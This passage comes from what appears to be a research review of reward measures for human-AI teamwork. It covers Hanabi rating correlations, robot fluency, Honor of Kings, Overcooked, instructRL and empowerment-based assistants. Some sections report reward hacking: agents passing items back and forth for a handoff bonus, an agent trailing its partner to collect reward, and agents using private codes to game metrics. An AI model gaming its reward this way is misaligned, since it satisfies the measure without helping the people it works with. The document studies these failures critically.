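| Off-Belief, level 2 | 23.4 | 14.8 | 2.82 | 4.74 | 0.27 | 0.104 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 11.9% |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.2 | 13.5 | 2.80 | 4.73 | 0.33 | 0.103 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 10.6% |

Some of these values depend on how long the games last. RandomBot soon loses its three lives, so its partners make mostly early-game moves. Its action-response entropy is therefore the lowest, even though its own moves are the most varied. RandomBot and HolmesBot rarely play a card they know will not fit, probably because their games end before they know much about their cards.

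### The correlations

Siu and colleagues calculated each correlation with the teamwork rating twice, with and without RandomBot, because RandomBot is so unlike the other agents. Because they ran many tests, they counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0028.

| Measurement | r with RandomBot | r without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score with people | 0.350 | 0.203 |
| Self-play | 0.447 | 0.168 |
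| Intra-algorithm cross-play (learned agents only) | – | 0.234 |
| Inter-algorithm cross-play | 0.370 | 0.047 (not significant) |
| Action entropy | −0.086 (not significant) | 0.301 |
| Action-response entropy | 0.466 | 0.233 |
| Instantaneous coordination (curve) | 0.517 | 0.332 |
| Context independence | −0.028 (not significant) | −0.218 |
| G1, discards a playable card | −0.447 | −0.200 |
| G2, plays an unplayable card | 0.332 | 0.058 (not significant) |
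| G3, plays a playable card | 0.421 | 0.166 |

With RandomBot included, many of the correlations mostly show that people dislike an agent that plays at random. Developers already know this, so the right-hand column, which excludes RandomBot, is more useful. In that column, instantaneous coordination and action entropy have the strongest correlations with ratings, ahead of every score.

Inter-algorithm cross-play predicts ratings poorly. Other-Play and Any-Play score highest on it but received low ratings, and they also scored lower with people than the Off-Belief agents did. The laboratory's researchers had earlier argued that this measure best predicts how an agent will do with people. Siu and colleagues note that a different pool of test agents could have produced a higher or lower correlation.

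The paper's appendix gives different figures for some results. Without RandomBot, it lists 0.327 instead of 0.332 for instantaneous coordination and a p-value of 0.37 instead of 0.344 for inter-algorithm cross-play, but neither difference matters. For action-response entropy, it lists a correlation of 0.322 instead of 0.233, which would make this the second-best predictor. The lower figure is probably correct. In a straight-line fit, the slope divided by the correlation equals the standard deviation of the ratings divided by that of the measurement. Using the published slopes and weighting agents equally, a correlation of 0.233 implies that the ratings have a standard deviation of 7.8 points, which is within the range of 7.3 to 7.8 implied by the other measurements. A correlation of 0.322 implies a standard deviation of only 5.6 points.

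### Moves that people called questionable

The button for marking the agent's last move as questionable provides evidence about single moves. Of the clicks that followed a discard by the agent, 13 percent concerned G1. Of the clicks that followed a card the agent had played, 43 percent concerned G2. Both moves are rare in games among AI agents. G1 accounts for at most 0.5 percent of turns for every agent except RandomBot, and G2 for at most 1.2 percent. (The text of the paper puts G2 below 0.5 percent for all agents but Other-Play, but its table shows 0.8 to 1.2 percent for five others.)

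The click figures are percentages of discards or of plays, while the others are percentages of all turns. Despite these different bases, the contrast is large enough to suggest that people notice such moves and object to them. G1 and G2 would therefore be natural choices for the penalty on trust-breaking moves that the laboratory proposed in 2021.

But a penalty on G1 would miss 87 percent of the complaints about discards, and a penalty on G2 would miss 57 percent of the complaints about plays. One likely reason is that people can see the agent's cards and the agent can't. A person who watches the agent discard a useful card may object even if the agent couldn't have known what it was.

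### How high a correlation can go

Siu and colleagues describe the correlations as weak to moderate. However, the design of the study would keep them low even for an excellent measurement. Apart from the score with people, each measurement is a single number per agent, while people who play with the same agent give it different ratings. One can write person i's rating of agent j as

y_ij = m_j + d_ij

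where m_j is the agent's average rating and d_ij is the person's departure from it. These departures average zero for every agent, so a measurement x that is constant for each agent cannot covary with them. The covariance of x with the ratings therefore equals its covariance with the agents' averages. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

r(x, y) = r(x, m) · √s, where s = var(m) / var(y)

If differences between agents' average ratings account for 15 percent of the variance in individual ratings, a measurement that predicts those averages perfectly has a correlation of only √0.15, or about 0.39, with individual ratings. The 15 percent is calculated with each agent weighted by its number of ratings.

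The paper doesn't report s, but its results give a minimum. No measurement calculated from the agent alone can have a correlation above √s, so the correlation of 0.332 for instantaneous coordination means that s is at least 11 percent when RandomBot is excluded. The table converts the published correlations into correlations with the agents' average ratings for three possible values of s.

| Measurement | Published r | If s = 12% | If s = 15% | If s = 25% |
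|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous coordination | 0.332 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Action entropy | 0.301 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Action-response entropy | 0.233 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Context independence | −0.218 | −0.63 | −0.56 | −0.44 |
| G1 | −0.200 | −0.58 | −0.52 | −0.40 |
| Self-play | 0.168 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Inter-algorithm cross-play | 0.047 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

A developer choosing among finished agents wants to know how much people in general will like each one, so the converted figures are the relevant ones. Based on those figures, action entropy could be a strong predictor of ratings.

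The score with people works differently, because it varies between people who play with the same agent. Its correlation with the ratings combines two relationships:

r = R_b · √(s_x · s_y) + R_w · √((1 − s_x) · (1 − s_y))

R_b is the correlation between the agents' average scores and their average ratings, and R_w is the correlation between scores and ratings among people who played with the same agent. s_x and s_y are the shares of the variance in scores and ratings that lie between agents. If both shares are 15 percent, the observed correlation of 0.203 could come from a perfect correlation between agents (R_b = 1) and almost none within them (R_w = 0.06), or from no correlation between agents (R_b = 0) and a correlation of 0.24 within them.

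Siu and colleagues report that an agent's average score with other AI agents predicts its ratings better than its score with people does, and they call this perhaps their most surprising result. Their comparison doesn't support this conclusion, because it uses an average over thousands of games for the AI scores but the results of individual teams for the human ones. A fairer comparison would first average each agent's scores with people. The paper doesn't give the correlation between those averages and the ratings, but it could be high, since the Off-Belief agents scored higher with people than Other-Play and Any-Play and also received better ratings.

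### Only seven agents

Without RandomBot, the converted correlations come from seven agents, or five for intra-algorithm cross-play. The published p-values are consistent with treating the roughly 400 remaining ratings as independent. They show that people like some agents in the study more than others, but not that the measurement explains why.

If each agent is one data point, a correlation across seven agents must exceed 0.75 to be significant at the 5 percent level, or about 0.93 with the study's own correction for 18 tests. With s at 15 percent, the correlation for action entropy narrowly passes the lower threshold but not the higher one.

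Even a measurement unrelated to preference would show some correlation by chance. With seven points, a straight line fitted to two unrelated quantities explains a sixth of the variance on average. With s at 15 percent, this corresponds to a published correlation of about 0.16, so the results for self-play (0.168) and G3 (0.166) are about what an unrelated measurement would produce.

The best predictor has an additional advantage. For instantaneous coordination, the researchers fitted a parabola,

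y = a(x + b)² + c

which has three adjustable parameters, whereas a straight line has two. They had a reason to expect a peak: no coordination at all should annoy people, but an agent that coordinates only from one move to the next may neglect longer plans. Still, a parabola through seven unrelated points explains a third of the variance on average. At a 15 percent share, it would fit as well as the published one about one time in 14 by chance.

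The choice of agents also makes the correlations hard to interpret. Three of the seven agents come from one method, Off-Belief Learning, and people liked all three. Each of the four information-theoretic measurements separates these three from the other four. Any property that distinguishes Off-Belief agents from the rest would therefore correlate with the ratings. The data can't show whether people like varied moves or some other feature of Off-Belief agents, such as hints that make sense when taken literally.

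With RandomBot removed, HolmesBot has an extreme value on all nine measurements in the table of averages. If each agent counts equally, it accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in context independence and 74 percent of that in action-response entropy. Removing a single agent can also greatly change G2's correlation with the ratings, which is 0.332 for all eight agents and 0.058 without RandomBot. It became −0.155 when Siu and colleagues also removed HolmesBot.

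More agents with fewer ratings each would have given a clearer answer. Suppose 40 agents had received 12 ratings each, which takes about as many participants, and s is 15 percent. The averages would be noisier, so a true correlation of 0.6 between a measurement and the agents' popularity would appear as about 0.49, but this is still well above the 0.31 needed for significance with 40 agents.

### From correlations to rewards

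Siu and colleagues conclude that a "general purpose" reward for training collaborative agents is unlikely to exist. They argue that Hanabi restricts communication so tightly that few other influences interfere, so if no measurement strongly predicts preference there, none will in freer settings. The ceiling on the correlations weakens this argument, because even a perfect measurement might have shown only a moderate correlation. More convincingly, they suggest that people like varied moves in Hanabi because a partner who discards on every turn is useless, but that people on a production line may want a partner who always does the same thing. They expect scores and dominated moves to carry over to other tasks more easily, since almost any task has better and worse results.

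In place of a single measure, they propose a reward that blends task scores with the information-theoretic and game-theoretic measurements, and they suggest using their correlation results to choose the weights. In outline:

r = r_task + w₁ · (entropy) + w₂ · (coordination) − w₃ · (dominated moves) + …

The published slopes would be poor weights for a blended reward, because each comes from a separate regression. For example, the slope for action entropy predicts that people will rate the level 4 Off-Belief agent 6.5 points higher than HolmesBot. The predicted difference is 5.2 points from action-response entropy, 5.1 from context independence, 4.5 from G1, 3.7 from self-play and 2.5 from G3. These are six estimates of the same difference, but a blended reward would add them up to more than 27 points on a scale of about 35. Siu and colleagues tried to estimate the weights jointly, but the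 result was unstable because the measurements are so strongly correlated. The two entropies, for example, correlate at 0.93 across the seven agents.

The slope for G1 needs particular care. The paper reports that an increase of one percentage point in G1 goes with a drop of 9 points in the teamwork rating. But the seven agents range only from 0 to 0.5 percent, so the data cover half of that increase. If the line continued to RandomBot's 4.1 percent, RandomBot's rating would be about 32 points below HolmesBot's, which is nearly the whole scale. The slope with RandomBot included is 2.5 points per percentage point. (The paper contrasts the 9 points with a gain of 1.21 points for G3, but that figure includes RandomBot. Without it, the gain is 0.64.)

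Most participants probably never saw HolmesBot discard a playable card, the move that the slope seems to describe. They played only four games with each agent. At about 33 turns per player in a full-length game, a rate of 0.5 percent means one such discard every six games, and HolmesBot's games are shorter. Unless HolmesBot discards playable cards much more often with people than with programs, its G1 rate can't explain most of its rating. G1 may instead indicate generally careless play.

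RandomBot is a case of extremal Goodhart and shows what could happen if an agent maximized action entropy alone. It has the highest entropy of the eight agents, 2.91, compared with at most 2.82 for the others. The line fitted to the other seven agents predicts that people would rate RandomBot about 2.5 points above the level 2 Off-Belief agent, but they rated it lowest of all.

Splitting the entropy in two would help:

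H(move) = I(move; situation) + H(move | situation)

The first term measures how much the agent's moves depend on what it sees, and the second measures how random they are in a given situation. Nearly all of RandomBot's entropy is in the second term. For an agent that always makes the same move in the same situation, the second term is zero. Rewarding the first term alone would not favour random play, but it would reward any dependence on the situation, even if a human partner finds it senseless.

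Instantaneous coordination has the same weakness. It depends only on how predictable the replies are, not on what they mean, so an agent trained to hit the preferred value could reach it with a private code. Siu and colleagues doubt that this measure could serve as a reward, since the preferred value probably changes with the task and the strategy.

The measurements also differ in how soon they become available. A program can detect G1, G2 and G3 after a single move, whereas the entropies and context independence describe distributions over many games and give little indication of which move to change. Even penalizing dominated moves has a drawback. Siu and colleagues mention move 37 in the Go match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which observers first took for a mistake and later recognized as pivotal. They suggest that developers either train an agent to avoid moves that look wrong to its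 partner or have the agent explain them in advance.

### Fluency in human-robot teams

Researchers in robotics have looked for similar measures in timing. Hoffman (2019), in *Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration*, set out questionnaires and objective measures for how smoothly a person and a robot work together, and Siu and colleagues took most of their eight statements from this work. *Cyber-Physical Testbed for Human-Robot Collaborative Task Planning and Execution* (2019) defines the four objective measures as percentages of the total task time:

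- human idle time, when the person is inactive
- robot idle time, when the robot is inactive
- concurrent activity, when both are active
- functional delay, between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's

*MAD-TN* (2019) presents a tool for analysing these timings. It adds the time when both partners are inactive and the resource delay, which is the time between when a partner needs something, such as a part or a free workspace, and when it becomes available.

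Hoffman tested the four original measures by showing people simulations of a human and a robot taking turns. Viewers rated fluency lower when functional delay was longer but higher when human idle time was longer, perhaps because they thought the person was resting. Their ratings did not correlate with the other two measures.

Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, repeated the test with videos of a real robot arm. They made five sets of three videos. The videos in each set showed the same robot and workspace but differed in timing. About 50 people watched each set and rated every video on eight statements. The table lists the statements for which the researchers found any evidence of a difference. The Bayes factor in brackets is how well the data fit a difference divided by how well they fit no difference. A value of 1 favors neither,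 and values above 10 are strong evidence of a difference.

| Measure | Values in the three videos | Statements with evidence of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Human idle time | 86%, 83%, 73% | the human was the most important member (6.7) |
| Functional delay | 8%, 2%, −5% | the robot was uncooperative (1.5); the robot contributed to fluency (1.5) |
| Robot idle time | 53%, 50%, 44% | the team worked fluently (2.1); the robot was uncooperative (1.2) |
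| Both active; both idle | 28%, 36%, 49%; 5%, 4%, 3% | the team worked fluently (18.5) |
| Resource delay | 24%, 18%, 6% | the team worked fluently (2.1) |

A negative functional delay means one partner starts before the other has finished. Only seven of the 40 comparisons favoured a difference, and only one did so strongly. Human idle time, one of Hoffman's two predictors, did not affect ratings of fluency. Concurrent activity, which had not predicted anything in the simulations, produced the clearest result, although the same videos also differed in how long both partners were idle.

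This design tests a surrogate better than a comparison of finished agents does, because the researchers deliberately varied the timing and kept most other things the same. It also shows why choosing a reward from a single correlation is risky. A robot trained to increase human idle time could do so by making its partner wait, which people watching a video may see as rest but the partner may not.

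The questionnaire also adds uncertainty. According to an expert review in the HRI Scale Database's *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), Hoffman's article reports reliability and validity but no test of whether the statements measure one quality or several. The same question applies to the teamwork rating. If people weigh trust, predictability and understanding differently, two agents with the same total may have different faults.

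### Reading more into a hint than its literal content

A further Hanabi measure, published in September 2026, concerns the conventions that the entropies capture only indirectly. *The Convention Gap* compares how often players' cards fail to fit with how often they would fail if the hints carried only their literal meaning:

gap = (1/N) · Σ p̂ᵢ − (1/N) · Σ yᵢ

N is the number of cards played. For each card, p̂ is the probability of failure given the literal hints and all visible cards, and y is 1 if the card failed and 0 if it fitted.

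Suppose hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue and to a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack is at 1 and the blue stack is at 3, so only the red 2 and the blue 4 fit. Excluding the copies the player can see, the card could be any of eight, three of which fit, so the literal probability of failure is 5/8. A player who succeeds with such cards much more often than three times in eight is probably getting information from the partner's choice of hint or its timing.

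The paper proves that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what the game has revealed, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. It then calculates the gap for several collections of games. Full, Intentional and Outer are rule-based agents from an older study. Outer gives hints that add information. Intentional chooses hints based on what it wants the person to do, and Full also interprets the person's hints as signs of what the person wants it to do.

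| Whose cards | Literal failure probability | Actual failures | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People playing with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| People playing with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
| People playing with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
| People playing with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |
| Rule-based agents with one another | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-Belief level 1, self-play | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
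| Off-Belief level 2, self-play | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
| Off-Belief level 4, self-play | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 |

People took about the same literal risk with all three partners but failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. The game program assigned partners at random for each game, and the difference persisted among people who had played with both agents. Only 43.5 percent of the cards that Outer's hints pointed to were playable, against 57.4 percent for Full and 59.3 percent for Intentional, although Outer's hints ruled out the largest share of possibilities across the person's hand. When people played a card right after a hint, the play failed 30.8 percent of the time with Outer and about 8 percent of the time with the other two.

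The paper does not relate the gap to people's ratings of their partners. It cites an experiment by Liang and colleagues (2019) in which 41 percent of participants thought an agent that hinted by implication was human, compared with 24 percent for an agent whose hints aimed to reduce uncertainty. The Off-Belief agents of levels 1, 2 and 4 allow a rough comparison because they were also rated in the 2025 study. Their gaps in self-play range from 1.6 to 19.9 points, yet all three were among the best-liked agents, so a large gap doesn't seem necessary for a good rating.

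Maximizing the gap in self-play would be a mistake, because two copies of an agent with a private code could play cards that look risky but almost never fail. They would have a large gap and baffle a person. A larger gap also doesn't mean better play. Full's own cards had a gap of 16.9 points and failed 15.4 percent of the time, while Intentional and Outer almost never took a risk and almost never failed. In games with people, the gap does measure whether they can act on an agent's hints, but it requires human players. The share of hinted cards that are playable can be computed after every hint without a human player, but it has separated only three agents so far and nobody has compared it with ratings.

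## Agents trained on a designed stand-in and then judged by people

The 2025 Hanabi study measured existing agents. A stricter test is to train an agent on a chosen measure and have people play with it, and ideally also with a second agent that differs only in its reward. Several teams have tried versions of this test, but their comparison agents usually differ in more than the reward.

### Rewarding an agent for its partner's gains

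In the multiplayer game Honor of Kings, two teams of five players fight to destroy each other's base. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a match. A high "most valuable player" (MVP) score, which rates a player's own contribution, got more votes than winning. The other popular goals were taking part in team fights, achieving highlights such as double kills, and collecting resources. The researchers turned the four goals other than winning into a second reward, r_human, based on events in the game. For example, it gives 1 point when the human player kills an opponent, −1 when the player dies, and 2 for a highlight.

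The obvious objective is

r = r_task + α · r_human

where α sets the weight of the human's goals. An agent that trained on this sum followed its partner around for the whole match, and its team won far fewer matches. It earned reward whenever the partner did well, even if it had not helped. Gao and colleagues therefore subtract what the partner would have achieved anyway, and call the remainder the human gain:

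gain(s, a) = E[ G | s, a ] − V₀(s)

G is the total r_human that the partner collects from situation s onwards if the agent takes action a. V₀ is the total the partner could expect with the original agent. Training has two stages:

1. Freeze the original agent, Wukong, which had trained only to win. Let it play alongside a program that imitates people, and train a network to estimate V₀ from these matches.
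2. Continue training the agent. Compare each action's gain with the average positive gain in that situation, and add the difference, multiplied by α = 2, to the usual signal for winning. In half of the matches the agent plays only with other agents, so that it doesn't forget how to win.

The two stages took 12 and 40 hours on 288 graphics processors.

Subtracting V₀ can't fully explain why this agent behaved better than the one that followed its partner around. V₀ depends only on the situation, so subtracting it doesn't change the average direction in which this kind of algorithm moves the policy. The paper's text also describes a filter that could change that direction by ignoring actions that bring the human no positive gain. In the pseudocode, however, the filter applies only to the network that estimates the average gain. If the pseudocode is right, both agents were trained toward the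 same objective on average, and the difference in behavior came from noise in their learning signals or from other details of the algorithm.

The 30 players, half ranked in the top 1 percent of players and half in the top 30 percent, then tested the agents. Each played 20 matches with four copies of either the original agent or the new one as teammates, without knowing which. After every match, they rated their teammates from 1 to 5.

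| | Top 1%, original | Top 1%, human gain | Top 30%, original | Top 30%, human gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Gaming experience | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
| Overall preference | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

Both groups rated the new agent more than a point higher, although they won less often with it. The percentages are consistent with about 150 matches per column, and with so few matches a drop of this size could be due to chance. But the win rate also fell slightly in simulation, where each agent played 10,000 matches, so the new agent probably does win slightly less often. Players earned $5 a match plus $2 for a win, so a drop of 5 percentage points in the win rate cost them about ten cents a match.

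Two features of the experiment may have inflated the ratings. First, the researchers told players beforehand that their teammates would help them achieve their individual goals, which may have led players to value such help. Second, the new agent had trained with a human-like partner in half of its matches, while the original agent never had, and this practice alone might have made the new agent more likeable. The agent trained on the simple sum had the same practice and would have been the right comparison, but Gao and colleagues left it out of the human tests because it won so rarely.

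They also varied α in simulation. A larger α helped the imitation program reach its goals, up to a point. Beyond that, the team lost so many matches that the program's MVP score also fell.

### Letting people set the weights

The players in that experiment had stated their goals in a survey, and every player got the same agent. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, let each person adjust the agent just before playing. They trained Overcooked agents on

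r = r_task + ω₁b₁ + ω₂b₂ + ω₃b₃

where b₁, b₂ and b₃ are 1 when the agent itself delivers a soup, puts an onion in a pot or puts a soup in a dish, and 0 otherwise. At the start of each training episode, the program draws the weights ω at random from a normal distribution and gives each agent its own weights as an input. A single network thus learns many ways of working. Afterwards a person can choose between them by setting a weight to 1 ("encourage"), 0 ("neutral") or −1 ("discourage"). McDonald and Gonzalez call this behaviour shaping. They trained these agents, and ordinary self-play agents for comparison, for 500 million steps.

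In a first experiment, the controls stayed hidden and all weights were 0. Fifty-nine people played 45-second rounds with both kinds of agent in five kitchens and chose the partner they preferred. In four kitchens, teams with the behaviour-shaping agent delivered significantly more soups, and most people preferred that agent. The exception was Forced Coordination, where the person only passes supplies across the counter. None of the three extra rewards concerns that role, so the agent had not trained with partners who varied in it. With the weights at 0, the agent is rewarded only for the ordinary score, so this experiment tests varied training partners, as in Any-Play, rather than a new stand-in for preference.

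The second experiment did test preference for something other than score. In each of two kitchens, 116 people played three rounds with each of three partners. They could set one partner's weights and see another's without changing them, while the third's were hidden. The same network controlled all three partners. After each round, participants rated how predictable, effective and enjoyable the partner was on a 21-point scale. The table shows how much each factor changed these ratings in a regression that also controlled for the kitchen and the weights.

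| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more soup delivered | 0.90 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Settings visible but fixed, compared with hidden | 1.76 | 0.39 (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Settings under the person's control, compared with hidden | 2.09 | 1.55 | 1.39 |

Controlling the partner's settings made it seem more effective and enjoyable by about as much as one extra soup did. Merely seeing the settings made it seem more predictable, but not significantly more effective or enjoyable. How much people like a partner therefore depends partly on what they know about it and what they can decide, and a surrogate calculated from the agent's moves would not measure this. The regression doesn't show whether people enjoyed control for its own sake or chose settings that suited their way of cooking.

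Choosing a partner's settings also raised participants' expectations. Participants rated a partner as less effective and less enjoyable when they thought it had not followed its settings, and this effect was about 30 percent stronger when they had chosen the settings themselves.

For a final round in each kitchen, participants could choose any of the three partners, and most chose the one they could control. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one task and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for a predictable partner with a clear role. If so, people were willing to give up some points for such a partner, and an agent trained only on the score would not have offered them that choice.

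### Rewarding actions that teammates follow up

Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, reward an agent for creating opportunities for its teammates to act, such as putting an onion on the counter where another cook can reach it. Agents learn this slowly from task reward because the points arrive only after other players take several more steps.

At each moment, their method picks out the action expected to change the shared situation most, based on where the players and objects are and who is holding what. It then checks whether a teammate takes that action within the next four steps. Two networks learn to predict this follow-up. One sees only the current situation, and the other also sees what the agent has just done. The influence reward is

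r_inf = average over teammates of max(q₁ − q₀, 0)

where q₁ is the predicted probability of a follow-up given the agent's action, and q₀ is the probability without that information. An action earns nothing if the teammate would probably have done the same anyway. The time limit matters. In a three-player kitchen called Pipeline, where items have to pass along a chain of cooks, allowing four steps instead of one raised the score by 32 percent, and allowing seven lowered it again by the same percentage.

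A designer might prefer to reward handoffs directly. Sheng and Paleja tried this as a control, giving a bonus whenever one agent put an item down and another soon picked it up. They compared the results over 12 training runs in each of two three-player kitchens. No people played with these agents.

| Reward | Pipeline | Asymmetric Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 105.1 | 176.7 |
| Task reward and influence reward | 155.5 | 195.6 |
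| Task reward and handoff bonus | 48.0 | 107.7 |

In some runs with the handoff bonus, the agents learned to pass items back and forth without making any soup. In others they largely ignored the bonus. The failure is especially clear in Pipeline, where no team can deliver a soup without handing items on. Handoffs and deliveries must therefore rise together among competent teams, yet rewarding handoffs cut the score by more than half, which is reward hacking. Biswas and colleagues had manually excluded this back-and-forth passing from their count of constructive pairs.

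Two features limit how much agents can gain from the influence reward. Its two networks keep learning as the agents change, so once an exchange becomes routine, it can be predicted from the situation alone. The difference between q₁ and q₀ then shrinks, and so does the reward. The reward is also only a few thousandths of a point per step after weighting. Influence can still be unhelpful, since an agent that blocks a corridor also changes what its teammates do next.

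For this reason, Sheng and Paleja used the influence reward only for the first part of a longer procedure:

1. They trained five teams of agents on the task reward, the influence reward and a small bonus for moves that were unusual among the teams.
2. They trained a network to recognize, from the last 20 steps of play, which of the five teams the current players most resembled.
3. They trained new agents with members of these teams as partners. These agents earned the task reward plus a bonus whenever play came to resemble the higher-scoring teams more closely.
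4. They trained one final network to imitate the new agents.

The bonus in step 3 rewards improvements but does not penalize setbacks. In principle, an agent could collect it repeatedly by letting the team's play get worse and then recover, although the bonus's low weight reduces the incentive to do so.

Thirty people tested the final agent against two others, MEP and GAMMA, which had trained with varied partners. Ten played alone with each agent, and the other 20 formed ten pairs, each joined by one agent. Team scores were significantly higher with the final agent in four of the 12 comparisons, which covered three kitchens, two team sizes and two rival agents. In two-player Pipeline it averaged 251.4, against 217.0 for MEP and 173.7 for GAMMA. In three-player Forced Coordination it averaged 479.1, against 435.1 for MEP and 423.0 for GAMMA. The published p-value for the comparison with GAMMA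 in two-player Pipeline, 0.0039, is the lowest this test can produce with ten participants and two comparisons, so all ten must have scored higher with the final agent.

Participants' ratings of each agent for fluency, trust, satisfaction and balance of work were less clear. Sheng and Paleja describe the new agent's ratings as generally favourable, but conclude only that its higher scores did not make people think much worse of it. People who played in pairs still trusted their human teammate more. The experiment tested the procedure as a whole, so the influence reward may have contributed little to the scores or the ratings.

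### Choosing a convention with an instruction

Training on the score alone doesn't lead a Hanabi agent to conventions that people find natural. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) introduces instructRL, which lets a person describe the desired convention in a sentence and uses a language model to judge which moves fit the description.

An example is a game in which Alice can see which of five balls are worth 1 point and which are worth −1, but Bob can't. Alice says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob picks up a ball or ends the game. Each ball he picks up goes back on the table with a value of −1. Ordinary reinforcement learning can settle on any code that links Alice's numbers to Bob's choices. People would expect Bob to take the ball Alice names, and to stop when she repeats a number, because a repeated ball can only lose a point. The instruction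 "Select the same number as Alice" points the agent towards this solution. A language model with about six billion parameters could not work out when Bob should stop, so the agent had to learn that part from the game reward.

For Hanabi, a program describes the situation and each possible move in words and asks the language model whether the move fits the instruction. The answers become a probability p for each move. The version of the method based on Q-learning, which estimates the future points Q that each move will bring, has the agent choose the move with the highest

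Q(h, m) + λ · log p(m | h, instruction)

where h is the history of the game, m is a move and λ is the weight of the instruction. Because the language model only answers yes or no, every approved move gets the same head start over every other move. If two conventions are worth the same number of points, the head start decides between them. If following the instruction would cost more points than the head start is worth, the agent ignores it.

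Hu and Sadigh exclude this term from the estimate of future points, so the agent can't raise its return by accumulating approved moves, the way the Overcooked agents did with handoffs. Their second version, for the PPO algorithm, penalizes the agent for deviating from the language model's probabilities, much like the penalties for deviating from a reference policy.

Different instructions produced Hanabi agents that were equally strong but played differently. In games with people, teams coordinated significantly better when the person knew which instruction the agent had followed. The instruction therefore works partly by informing the person, as the visible settings in Overcooked do. Such results measure how well people and agents play together, but people do not necessarily enjoy a convention they can follow. The method also requires a program that can describe moves in words, which is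 easy for "discard your oldest card" but hard for the joint angles of a robot arm.

### Keeping the person's options open

All the rewards so far depend on somebody stating what people want from the task. Empowerment avoids this. It measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next:

empowerment(s) = max I(a₁…aₙ ; sₙ)

Here a₁…aₙ are the person's next n actions from situation s, and sₙ is the situation after them. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the outcome, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If the person can reliably bring about N different outcomes, empowerment is log₂ N bits. If an assistant opens a door and doubles the number of places the person can reach, empowerment rises by one bit, regardless of where the person wants to go.

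*AvE* (2020), an early test with people, paired participants with a computer "copilot" and reported that it helped them. Calculating empowerment exactly was too slow for live use, so the copilot relied on a proxy that the paper describes as inaccurate. The result therefore supports the proxy more than empowerment itself. The paper also found that empowerment was not the best method when the assistant could infer the person's goal accurately, because an assistant that maximizes empowerment also spends effort on options the person doesn't need.

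Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that suggests code while a programmer types. When the next few lines are predictable, writing them gives the programmer little influence over the final program. The assistant should therefore write these lines and stop at the first real decision. To train it, the researchers took programs that people had written, cut each one at a random point, and had the assistant learn to continue it for i tokens (words or parts of words), where i is the largest number for which

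−log p(next i tokens | program so far) < η

A second language model supplies the probability p, and η is a threshold. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The continuation's probability is 0.77 after three tokens and 0.23 after four, so with a cut-off at 0.5 the assistant learns to write three tokens and stop.

Eighteen people wrote code with this assistant and with a strong baseline assistant, and 78 percent (14 people) preferred the new one. The published p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.03. The new assistant made 38 percent fewer suggestions, but people accepted them at a 31 percent higher rate and later deleted 26 percent less of the text they had accepted. If the 38 and 31 percent figures are both relative to the baseline, people accepted about 19 percent fewer suggestions in total, so a developer who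 used that total as a surrogate would have picked the less popular assistant.

The assistant learned to imitate human code, and empowerment only determined where each suggestion should end. Programmers may simply like short suggestions that are probably right, so the experiment doesn't show that they valued having more control. Ellis and colleagues do show that an assistant can learn to make such suggestions from existing text alone, without ratings.

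Two other works suggest that empowerment can conflict with what people want. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant that helps one person can reduce a bystander's empowerment, which earlier work missed because it mostly studied one assistant with one simulated user. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users in real conversations with AI assistants gave higher approval to interactions with more potential to disempower them. That study uses the term more broadly than the formula does, so the two findings are not direct opposites. Still, an assistant that leaves important decisions to its users may sometimes get worse ratings as a result. Empowerment would then be a poor predictor of preference, even if it served the users better in the long run.

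### A partner-aware agent that no person judged

*Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) addresses a different fault in language models, their tendency to accept bad suggestions too readily. In one of its tasks, a group has to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The visible sides show U, S, 8 and 9. The right choice is to turn over U and 9, but a partner may suggest 8, which can't disprove the rule.

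Their objective is

J = E[task reward] − λ₁ · KL(π, π_ref) − λ₂ · KL(π, π_cf)

KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, π is the agent's policy, and π_ref is a reference policy. The new part is π_cf, the probabilities the same model gives when given a prompt stating that the partner's suggestion will definitely not help. The last penalty grows when the agent's answer depends on assuming the suggestion is useful. The agent learned best with λ₂ at 0.2. At 1.0, it put consistency ahead of solving the task.

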